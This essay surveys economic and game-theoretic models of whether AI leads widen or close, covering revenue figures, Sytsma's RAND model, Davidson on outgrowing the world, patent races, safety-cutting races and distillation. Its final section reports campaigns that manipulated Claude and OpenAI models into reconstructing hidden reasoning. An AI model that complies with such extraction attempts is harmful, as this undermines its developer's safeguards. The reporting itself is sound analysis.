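So far, leading in income has not protected AI companies from being overtaken. At the start of 2025, OpenAI earned more than five times as much as Anthropic. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) dates the change in lead to the second quarter of 2026. The difference is partly due to accounting, because when customers buy access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share. But accounting can't explain most of a swing that large. You and Bye suggest that coding agents had become useful enough to create a surge in demand, so a new product mattered more than OpenAI's earlier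 lead in income.

Reinvestment can also hurt a leader if its income falls. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $81 billion and purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Nearly all of the commitments were for computing, and about half were due by the end of 2030. Anthropic's customers have made no similar commitments to it. Kahn warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that the company's profit margins would suffer if demand slowed. In the example above, a leader whose income fell from 100 to 70 would go from investing 20 a year to losing 10.

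More use doesn't always bring more income either. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released its model GLM 5.3 Flash with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Within 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 88 to 22 percent as other companies offered the same model, according to 张 in *国内"AI六小龙"营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. The model's total use grew by 17 percent over the same period. Only about 8 percent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. A developer in this position loses information from its users as well as their money.

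A follower can invest money that it didn't earn from AI. Alibaba and ByteDance, for example, have large businesses outside AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's investment in AI at 15 to 20 percent of the American level. The two comparisons cover different companies, but they suggest that the investment gap is smaller than the income gap.

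### The RAND model

Past leads have tended to erode despite these loops. In a short essay, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Tobias Sytsma gives the examples of Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors. In a longer report of the same name for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models what would have to be different for AI. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead faster than the follower can respond. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, this doesn't imply military or political control.

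The model describes a leader and a follower, which may be countries or groups of countries. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a human can. It tracks the gaps between the two rivals directly, using the logarithm of each ratio. A log gap of 0 means that they are level, 0.69 that the leader is twice as far along, and 4.6 that it is 100 times as far along. There are four gaps:

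- x is the gap in technology, or how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI.
- z is the gap in deployment, or how much labour each economy has per person once its working AI systems are included.
- h is the gap in hardware for running AI.
- y is the gap in income per person.

The first three change as follows:

dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × (z − h)

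dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The term with τ applies only when z is larger than h. Hardware then binds, meaning that the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware lead allows.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
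| β | Learning by doing: how much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |

If λ₁ is negative, the technology gap closes by itself, for instance because the follower copies the leader. When λ₁ is −0.14, the log gap halves about every five years. If λ₁ is positive, the leader's growth advantage increases with its lead, as it does when the elasticity of improvement is above 1.

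Income depends on technology, deployment and capital, such as buildings and machines. If investment responds quickly, the log income gap is x + z, the sum of the log gaps in technology and deployment, or x + h when hardware limits deployment. Adding logarithms multiplies ratios, so a leader with twice the technology and three times the deployment has six times the income. If investment responds slowly, only 70 percent of the log gap reaches income at first. A leader with twice the technology and equal deployment would start with 1.6 times the income and approach twice as its capital caught up. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays divergence but can't prevent it.

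### When the gap closes and when it explodes

Once the head starts have faded and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gap closes only if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and

λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ

In Sytsma's model, the technology and deployment gaps between rivals widen each other, while copying and saturated markets shrink both. The gaps stabilize if the shrinking effects outweigh the widening ones. Richardson's model of arms races stabilizes under the same condition, but when the condition fails, the rivals' combined arms keep growing, rather than the gap between them as in Sytsma's model.

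When hardware binds, the leader learns only from the AI it can actually run. The loop then goes from hardware to technology, from technology to income, and from income back to hardware. If λ₁ is negative, and the other coefficients are within the ranges above, the gap closes when investment responds quickly and

λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ) > β × μ

Sytsma illustrates the model with four cases. The last two columns show how fast the log gap eventually grows or shrinks each year if investment responds quickly.

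| Case | λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ | β | ρ | μ | Plentiful hardware | Binding hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 each | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −18% | −22% |
| Stable gap | −0.15 each | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | +13% | −2% |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +70% | +15% |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | +14% | Does not bind |

In the development flywheel, each of the three gaps would close if they were not linked, but the links between technology and deployment are very strong. The product of their strengths is 0.81, about 20 times the 0.04 needed to make the gap explode. If the leader started 10 percent ahead in everything and hardware were plentiful, it would have 100 times the follower's income in less than five years. Hardware limits growth in this case, so reaching that ratio takes about 19 years.

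The stable gap is stable only because hardware is scarce. The product of its two links is 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.0225, so the gap would grow without limit if the leader could deploy as much AI as it wanted. When hardware limits deployment, the log gap shrinks by about 2 percent a year, so halving it would take more than 30 years. But if μ rose only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.065, the leader would reinvest enough for the gap to grow. A hardware shortage can therefore hold a leader back or protect its position, depending on how much of its income the leader spends on hardware.

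The model's largest ratios should be read with caution. When the log gap grows by a steady percentage, the ratio grows faster and faster. At 15 percent a year, the ratio takes about four and a half years to go from 10 to 100, and the same time to go from 100 to 10,000. Sytsma describes the straight-line equations as an approximation around a reference point. If catching up became easier as the gap widened, the ratio could level off at a large but finite value.

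### What the simulations show

Most of the coefficients are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Half the runs had fast investment and half had slow investment.

About 20 percent of the runs converged, no matter how long the head start lasted. Between 39 and 62 percent, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. At that ratio, a leader spending 10 percent of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income. The rest diverged much more slowly. After 20 years, their leaders were on average only about 30 percent richer than the followers, so divergence in the formal sense doesn't always lead to dominance.

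The longer head starts are already large leads. An average draw adds 0.5 a year to each log gap, which over 24 months gives the leader more than seven times the follower's income before any feedback. A three-month head start gives a lead of about 28 percent. The three-month runs are therefore the better test of whether a small gap can become a large one, and 39 to 46 percent of them still reached a hundredfold gap.

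These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma assumed for the coefficients, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about 62 percent of runs. The gap diverged in all of those runs, because no combination of the other coefficients within their ranges could offset a positive λ₁.

Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 runs reached that gap without it, meaning with a negative λ₁, and nearly all of them did so through reinvestment in hardware. About 1,500 runs were expected to have a negative λ₁, so roughly 5 percent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 78 percent of the rest. If λ₁ had only a 20 percent chance of being positive, about 20 percent of runs would be expected to reach a hundredfold gap, instead of 51 percent. The evidence on research that speeds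 up research doesn't settle whether 20 percent or the higher chance used in the runs is right.

The upper limit for λ₁ also has a weak basis. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research could make software progress about four times as fast. If half of software progress counts towards technology, and a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals copy it, the log gap widens by about 0.5 a year. But this figure is a constant growth advantage, like φ, whereas λ₁ multiplies the existing log gap. A λ₁ of 0.5 gives the same advantage only when the leader is 2.7 times ahead. At a tenfold gap it gives more than twice as much, and at a hundredfold gap nearly five times as much.

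The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence, and Sytsma acknowledges that there is no empirical precedent for either. If hardware never ran short, roughly 85 percent of the runs with a negative λ₁ would diverge, because the product of β and ρ, each drawn between 0 and 1, usually exceeds the small product of λ₁ and λ₂. Only about 44 percent of them diverged in the simulations, so the result depends heavily on hardware scarcity.

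The simulations are more useful for comparing mechanisms than for predicting outcomes. The hundredfold gap typically took about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, though the fastest runs took three. Sytsma also tested two ways for a follower to respond once the leader had five times its income. Full-stack denial slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, while ecosystem containment limits where the leader can sell and deploy its AI. The table shows how many of the runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap had not done so by year 20.

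| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works much better against reinvestment because it can break the loop in several places. The figures without self-reinforcement come from only about 80 runs, but the contrast is large. The weak result with self-reinforcement depends partly on the policy strength Sytsma assumed. Even strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, so λ₁ stays positive across 88 percent of the range from 0 to 0.5. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would have prevented more of these outcomes.

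Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented about 25 percent of hundredfold gaps if it began early enough. In the runs without self-reinforcement, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points. The difference between weak and strong denial was much larger than the differences between those starting points, so force seems to have mattered at least as much as timing in these runs.

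The assumption of AGI also matters. If people remain necessary for part of the work, each additional AI system adds less to output, which weakens every feedback loop that depends on deployment. Sytsma shows that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, though the need for people may change how quickly it appears.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Sytsma's two blocs grow without trading goods with each other. Writing for Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone, and he treats trade as one of the main obstacles. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. Once AI and robots can do all human work, it can spend its output on building more of them, and their output pays for the next ones. Davidson thinks growth would then become faster than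 exponential, so larger economies would pull ahead of smaller ones. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Since trading partners grow together, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States produces only about a quarter, but together with its allies it already produces more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. A share of 25 percent can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could, from 1:3 to 8:3.

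A bloc with a bare majority of world output would take a long time to become dominant. Under hyperbolic growth, a bloc that starts with 60 percent has to grow 16-fold to reach 90 percent, while the rest of the world grows 2.7-fold. A bloc that starts with 51 percent has to grow nearly 200-fold to reach the same share. Growth would have to keep accelerating throughout without running into a shortage of energy, materials or anything else.

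No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced chips, for example, takes machines and skills from many countries, and replacing them would be slow and expensive. Davidson doesn't think this defeats the argument. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead. If its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover from even a large loss.

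Davidson takes diffusion more seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed, and followers could do the same with AI and robots. The leader's own companies would help them, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States and American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling their systems abroad. An AI could guide workers in a German factory through building advanced robots, which would then be in Germany and could build more. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German firm might keep most of the profit.

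A government could ban such sales to stop diffusion, but this would weaken the leader's own loops of reinvestment and learning by doing. Its companies would lose the income that pays for their hardware and whatever they could have learned from foreign customers. Foreign buyers might also turn to a rival.

Members of a dominant bloc might also worry about setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could prevent a split.

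He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He isn't sure that any country would make this effort. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in one country might also try.

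A country could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country produced 90 percent of world output when it became possible to collect the rest of that energy, it might claim 90 percent of it. It would then keep its advantage even after others had copied all of its technology. It is less clear whether a country with 60 percent of output could claim much more than 60 percent of the energy, because the others would have good reason to resist.

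Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company would find it easier than a country to refuse trades that help its rivals, but it would start with far less. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI, owned $1 trillion of factories and robots, and had nine months before a competitor caught up. Its physical capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, to overtake the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion. He later raised the odds of a company outgrowing the world somewhat, because one whose AI had first rapidly improved itself might be able to build much faster.

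## Whether the leader or the follower tries harder

Growth laws and feedback loops determine what a rival's effort achieves, but rivals also choose how hard to try. The ratio between them can rise even without self-reinforcement if the leader works harder, while a follower that works harder may catch up despite the leader's advantages. Economists have studied this choice mostly through patent races, in which the first firm to complete an invention wins the patent.

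### Why a follower may quit

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race simple enough to work through by hand. Two firms must each complete a number of steps. In every round, a firm can stop, walk (one step) or run (two steps). Running costs more than twice as much as walking, so a firm without a rival would always walk. Each firm sees what the other did only after the round ends. If both finish in the same round, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

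Suppose the prize is worth 20. Walking covers one step a round and costs 1, while running covers two steps and costs 3. The leader is three steps from the finish and the follower is five. If the leader walked all the way, a running follower would overtake it in the third round and win 20 at a cost of 9. But after one round the leader would be two steps from the finish and the follower three, so the leader could run and win in the next round. It would do so if it expected the follower to keep running. The follower foresees this and quits at the start. The leader then walks to the finish and keeps 17 of the 20.

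The table shows the best strategies when the leader is three steps from the finish.

| Follower's position | Leader | Follower | Leader's expected gain | Follower's expected gain | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Runs | Runs | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| One step behind | Runs 57% of the time, otherwise walks | Quits 89% of the time, otherwise runs | 15.8 | 0 | 97% |
| Two steps behind | Walks | Quits | 17 | 0 | 100% |

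When the gap is one step, both firms have to be unpredictable. If the leader always walked, the follower would run and catch up, but if the leader always ran, the follower would quit and the leader would be wasting money. A one-step lead still raises the leader's chance of winning from 50 to 97 percent. A bigger prize would not bring back a follower two steps behind, because the leader would also fight harder for it.

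The lead that makes a follower quit depends on how quickly the firms can observe each other. If they could see each other's progress twice as often, a follower more than half a step behind would quit. As the delay in observing each other approaches zero, any lead, however small, is enough to make the follower quit. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

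The follower may drop out even when it could win by luck. In another version of the race, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, so either firm could win. The prize is too small to cover both firms' costs if they stay in until the end. The leader has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a rival that won't quit. The follower would have to drop out then, so it drops out now, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. This result holds only if the prize can support just one firm and the follower can never become the favourite.

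### How a follower gets back into the race

Leapfrogging, in which a follower overtakes the leader without first drawing level, removes the second condition. Fudenberg and colleagues divide the research into two stages, and the first ends with a breakthrough. A follower with less experience might make the breakthrough first, and the former leader might then quit, so it can be worthwhile for the follower to compete, sometimes only for a limited time. Once the leader has enough experience, it will keep going even if the follower makes the breakthrough first, so the follower has less to gain from continuing.

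Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Which firm wins depends partly on how much each values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress, so a small head start may not decide the race if the follower is better at research.

When progress is uncertain, the follower may reduce its effort instead of quitting. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. A small lead therefore tends to grow, though a run of bad luck can reverse it. Once one rival is far ahead, both can relax, and the gap may last because the follower has stopped trying rather than because the leader is improving quickly.

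A follower that is far behind may also try something riskier. In *Two Ways to the Top*, firms can innovate by a standard method or a "crazy" one, and success with either takes the follower past the leader. The follower switches to the crazy method when the gap becomes large enough. Making this method cheaper encourages followers that are far behind, but it reduces effort when the gap is small, because falling far behind becomes less harmful and getting far ahead becomes less profitable for the leader.

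### Who has more to gain

The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist has a stronger reason to invest than a newcomer. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, but if a newcomer held the patent on a rival product, each firm would earn 40. The newcomer would pay up to 40 a year for the patent. The monopolist would pay up to 60 a year to keep the newcomer out, even if it never used the patent. The monopolist has the stronger reason whenever it would earn more alone than the two firms would earn together as competitors.

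Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replies that Gilbert and Newbery assume nobody can sell the patent. If the newcomer is better at research, it can win the patent and sell it to the monopolist at a price between 40 and 60. The monopolist would keep its market but would no longer do the research.

A leader can also have less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does, because it already earns money from the old product. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect (Gilbert 2006, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*). Suppose an invention would make the old product worthless and earn its owner 120 a year. A newcomer would gain the full 120, but a monopolist already earning 100 a year from the old product would gain only 20.

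These arguments rest on different assumptions about what happens if the monopolist doesn't invest. If a rival is certain to make the invention when the monopolist doesn't, the monopolist will lose its 100 anyway, so it also has 120 at stake. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the replacement effect returns when the date of discovery is uncertain. The monopolist keeps earning 100 until somebody succeeds, and its own research tends to end those earnings sooner. It therefore invests less than a newcomer in an invention that would completely replace its product. A leader has the most reason to invest when a rival is close behind and the next advance would preserve some of the old product's value.

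Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, study whether the gap between two firms tends to grow, and find that the market tends to move in the direction that increases the firms' combined payoff, meaning their profits minus the cost of their efforts. In the patent example, the firms earn 80 together when they are level and 100 when one dominates. The leader gains 60 if it comes to dominate, while the follower gains only 40 if the firms end up level, so the leader has more reason to try hard. If level firms earned 55 each, perhaps because they sold different products, the follower would have 55 at stake and the leader only 45, so the gap would tend to close.

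The cost of effort can change this result. Two evenly matched firms may both spend heavily, and both save money once one has clearly won, which favours divergence. But expectations can also be self-fulfilling, and Budd and colleagues found cases in which the follower works harder than the leader even though every other effect favours the leader. The firms' profits therefore don't settle which one will try harder.

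### What real firms do

Philippe Aghion and colleagues tested a related theory in 2005 using data on British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell, forming an inverted U.

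Their explanation is that competition affects followers differently from firms that are level with their rivals. Level firms innovate to escape competition, because they earn little while they share a market and much more if they pull ahead. A follower that catches up only becomes a level firm, so fierce competition makes catching up less attractive. When competition is weak, many industries contain level firms, and more competition makes them work harder. When competition is strong, one level firm soon pulls ahead of the other, leaving more industries with a leader and a discouraged follower. The data also supported the prediction that the average technological gap is larger where competition is stronger. However, the simplest version of the theory can't explain a gap that keeps growing, because it assumes a leader can get only one step ahead.

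Other studies find less discouragement. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three that found that firms try to catch up when they are behind, and that being the challenger strengthens the incentive to innovate. Leading firms also tend to stay innovative. Kiedaisch cites a review of 33 papers on whether innovative firms remain so; 25 found high persistence and 2 found low persistence. Firms among the top 200 American spenders on research in 1976 still accounted for more than half of the top 200's spending in 2003. This suggests that leaders often keep investing, but not that their lead grows.

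The type of innovation may explain some of the disagreement. A cheaper production process is worth more to a larger firm because it saves money on more units. Gilbert finds moderate evidence for this advantage. For new products, he finds little evidence that monopoly encourages innovation and some evidence that competition does.

### Going faster by cutting safety

A rival can also speed up by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

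The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so with an enmity of 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and e is 0.5, for example, its safety level is 0.6. To win, the follower would have to reduce its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the follower has no reason to cut its safety that far. If the leader were any safer, the follower would benefit from cutting its own safety enough to win. The resulting chance of disaster is 40 percent, but it would be 80 percent if the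 lead were only 0.1.

When the teams know where they stand, a close race is therefore the most dangerous kind. The risk also depends on what they know. The table gives the probability of disaster when enmity is 1. A higher µ means capability matters more than risk-taking.

| Teams | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
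| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know the race is close has less reason to cut corners. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, so a disaster requires every team to be fairly weak. If all capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks when another team is close behind. But when enmity and µ are both low, making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

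In all three cases, the teams cut safety and accept a higher risk of disaster, but their order doesn't change and the most capable team still wins. In the patent race, the follower gives up because competing costs money even for a firm that loses. Here the follower keeps competing because only the winner's safety level matters, so a team's threat to be reckless does it no harm if it loses.

In this model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses its safety level once. Real developers can change their pace as they watch each other, which gives them more ways to compete and to cooperate.

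### When states would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would choose to pause work on artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant fields). Each state either races or pauses. A state that wins while racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states, but a state that wins while pausing has no such risk.

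The value of a safe win is 1, and the harm from losing control is C. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be worse than losing to the most hostile rival. The table applies their formulas to a case in which the winner takes everything and the states are fairly certain how much capability superintelligence requires. The first column shows the gap as the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

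| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In the second range, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, but would race if it expected the other to race. A larger gap makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway. It makes the follower less willing, because racing offers its only good chance of winning. When the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning and C is 2, the follower tries harder, racing while the leader pauses, and raises its own chance from 12 to 38 percent.

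Reducing the winner's advantage makes a pause easier. If the loser of a safe race still received 30 percent of the prize, two evenly matched states could agree to pause when C was as low as 0.8, instead of 1.6. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls, AI safety summits and new government institutes. These suggest growing concern, but we can't infer from them what value of C a government would use when deciding whether to race.

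The model also probably understates what states would lose by pausing. When both pause, one of them still wins the prize safely, and each has the same odds of winning as before. A real moratorium would delay the benefits for both, perhaps for a long time. Each state in the model also decides only once, so neither can resume its programme after discovering that the other has cheated.

### When companies share the risk of disaster

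*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which companies can change their pace at any time. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others proposed slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. In response, Fudenberg and Koh examine whether companies that care only about their own profits would slow down without government intervention.

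Two companies choose speeds between 0 and 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits becomes possible once the leader's capability exceeds the safety level, and the risk may rise as the leader gets further ahead. Each company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. Two companies that race instead of keeping to the safe pace each move faster by 0.5, so their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. A company that slows to the safe pace while its rival races gives up 0.5 × 2, or 1. These two numbers are the thresholds for the disaster risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate:

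- Below 0.5, the companies race, because even cooperation wouldn't pay.
- Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- Above 1, it no longer makes sense for both companies always to race, but keeping to the safe pace can still be stable.

Faster progress in safety makes cooperation easier because the companies give up less by keeping to the safe pace. If the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the thresholds to 0.2 and 0.4.

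The cooperative strategy closes the gap between the companies. The follower races until it catches up, while the leader slows down or stops, sometimes after racing a little further first. Once they are level, both keep to the safe pace. The leader accepts this only if it expects the follower to slow down too. In one example with a risk of 0.9, continuing to race is worth 0.3448 to the leader and waiting for a follower that will never slow down is worth 0.3396, so the leader races even though the difference is only 1.5 percent. A leader may also refuse to wait if its capability is already too far above the safety level, because waiting would then mean a long period of danger and lost growth.

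Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Suppose the companies release their models six months after building them and the safe pace is half the maximum. A company that secretly races can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival sees anything. If the risk is in the middle range, a long enough delay makes secret racing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their unreleased models. If the risk is below the lower threshold, the companies won't slow down even with complete openness.

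Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information because each team in their model chooses only once. A team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners, but it can't respond if the rival breaks an agreement. Companies that compete over time can respond, so seeing each other's progress can deter cheating. Neither model includes sabotage, however, and a rival that can see where the leader is vulnerable might attack there.

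## Copying, leaks and catching up

A follower doesn't have to repeat everything the leader did. In 1952, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that backwardness has advantages, because countries that industrialised late could adopt machines and methods that Britain had spent decades developing. The further behind a country was, the more it could borrow and the faster it could grow. But borrowing took capital and organisation. Gerschenkron thought that large investment banks had supplied these in Germany, and that the state had done so in Russia.

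Following takes fewer resources than leading, partly because a follower can avoid repeating the leader's failures. If a leader tries ten designs and one works, a follower that learns which one can skip the other nine.

A simple formula shows how far this can take a follower. Let G be the gap in doublings, so a G of 3 means the leader is 2 × 2 × 2, or eight times, as capable:

dG/dt = v − u − cG

The gap settles at (v − u)/c, where v and u are the doublings per year that the leader and the follower achieve through their own research, and c is how quickly the follower copies. For example, if v is 2, u is 1 and c is 1, the gap settles at one doubling, which puts the leader half a year ahead. The follower then improves as fast as the leader, with half of its doublings coming from its own research and half from copying. Copying can't close the gap completely, because the follower has less to copy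 as the gap shrinks.

### How advances spread between AI developers

AI developers learn from each other in several ways. A published paper describes a method, but a follower still has to rebuild it. An employee hired from a rival brings practical knowledge that papers leave out. Open or stolen weights give a follower a finished model, but not the methods or computers needed to build its successor.

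Distillation needs only a model's answers. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate the responses. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When the teacher belongs to a rival, the most valuable material is often the reasoning text it produces while working through a problem, so leading developers hide or summarise that text.

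In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

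Anthropic's later figures are much larger. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributes 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days to DeepSeek. Claude's interface normally returns a coded reference in place of its full reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Anthropic says Moonshot also secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own model's work, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

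OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar operation that began in July 2026. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing the models' hidden reasoning, without breaking the encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

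In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, name six companies and say distillation is the core of their strategy and lets them develop models faster and more cheaply. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but neither had been released by then. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

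The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic, for example, competes with these developers and supports export controls on chips. But OpenAI, Anthropic and the US agencies describe similar methods, so it is very likely that large campaigns took place. How much the campaigns helped is less certain, because the number of exchanges measures a company's effort rather than the improvement in its models. Anthropic reports that distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

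### What copying can't supply

A student model still needs computers to train on. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit copying as well as independent research. Chinese developers had been getting around these controls by renting American chips in other countries. Such chips were reportedly crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3 model (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). In November 2026, the United States began to require an export licence for chips going to overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s.

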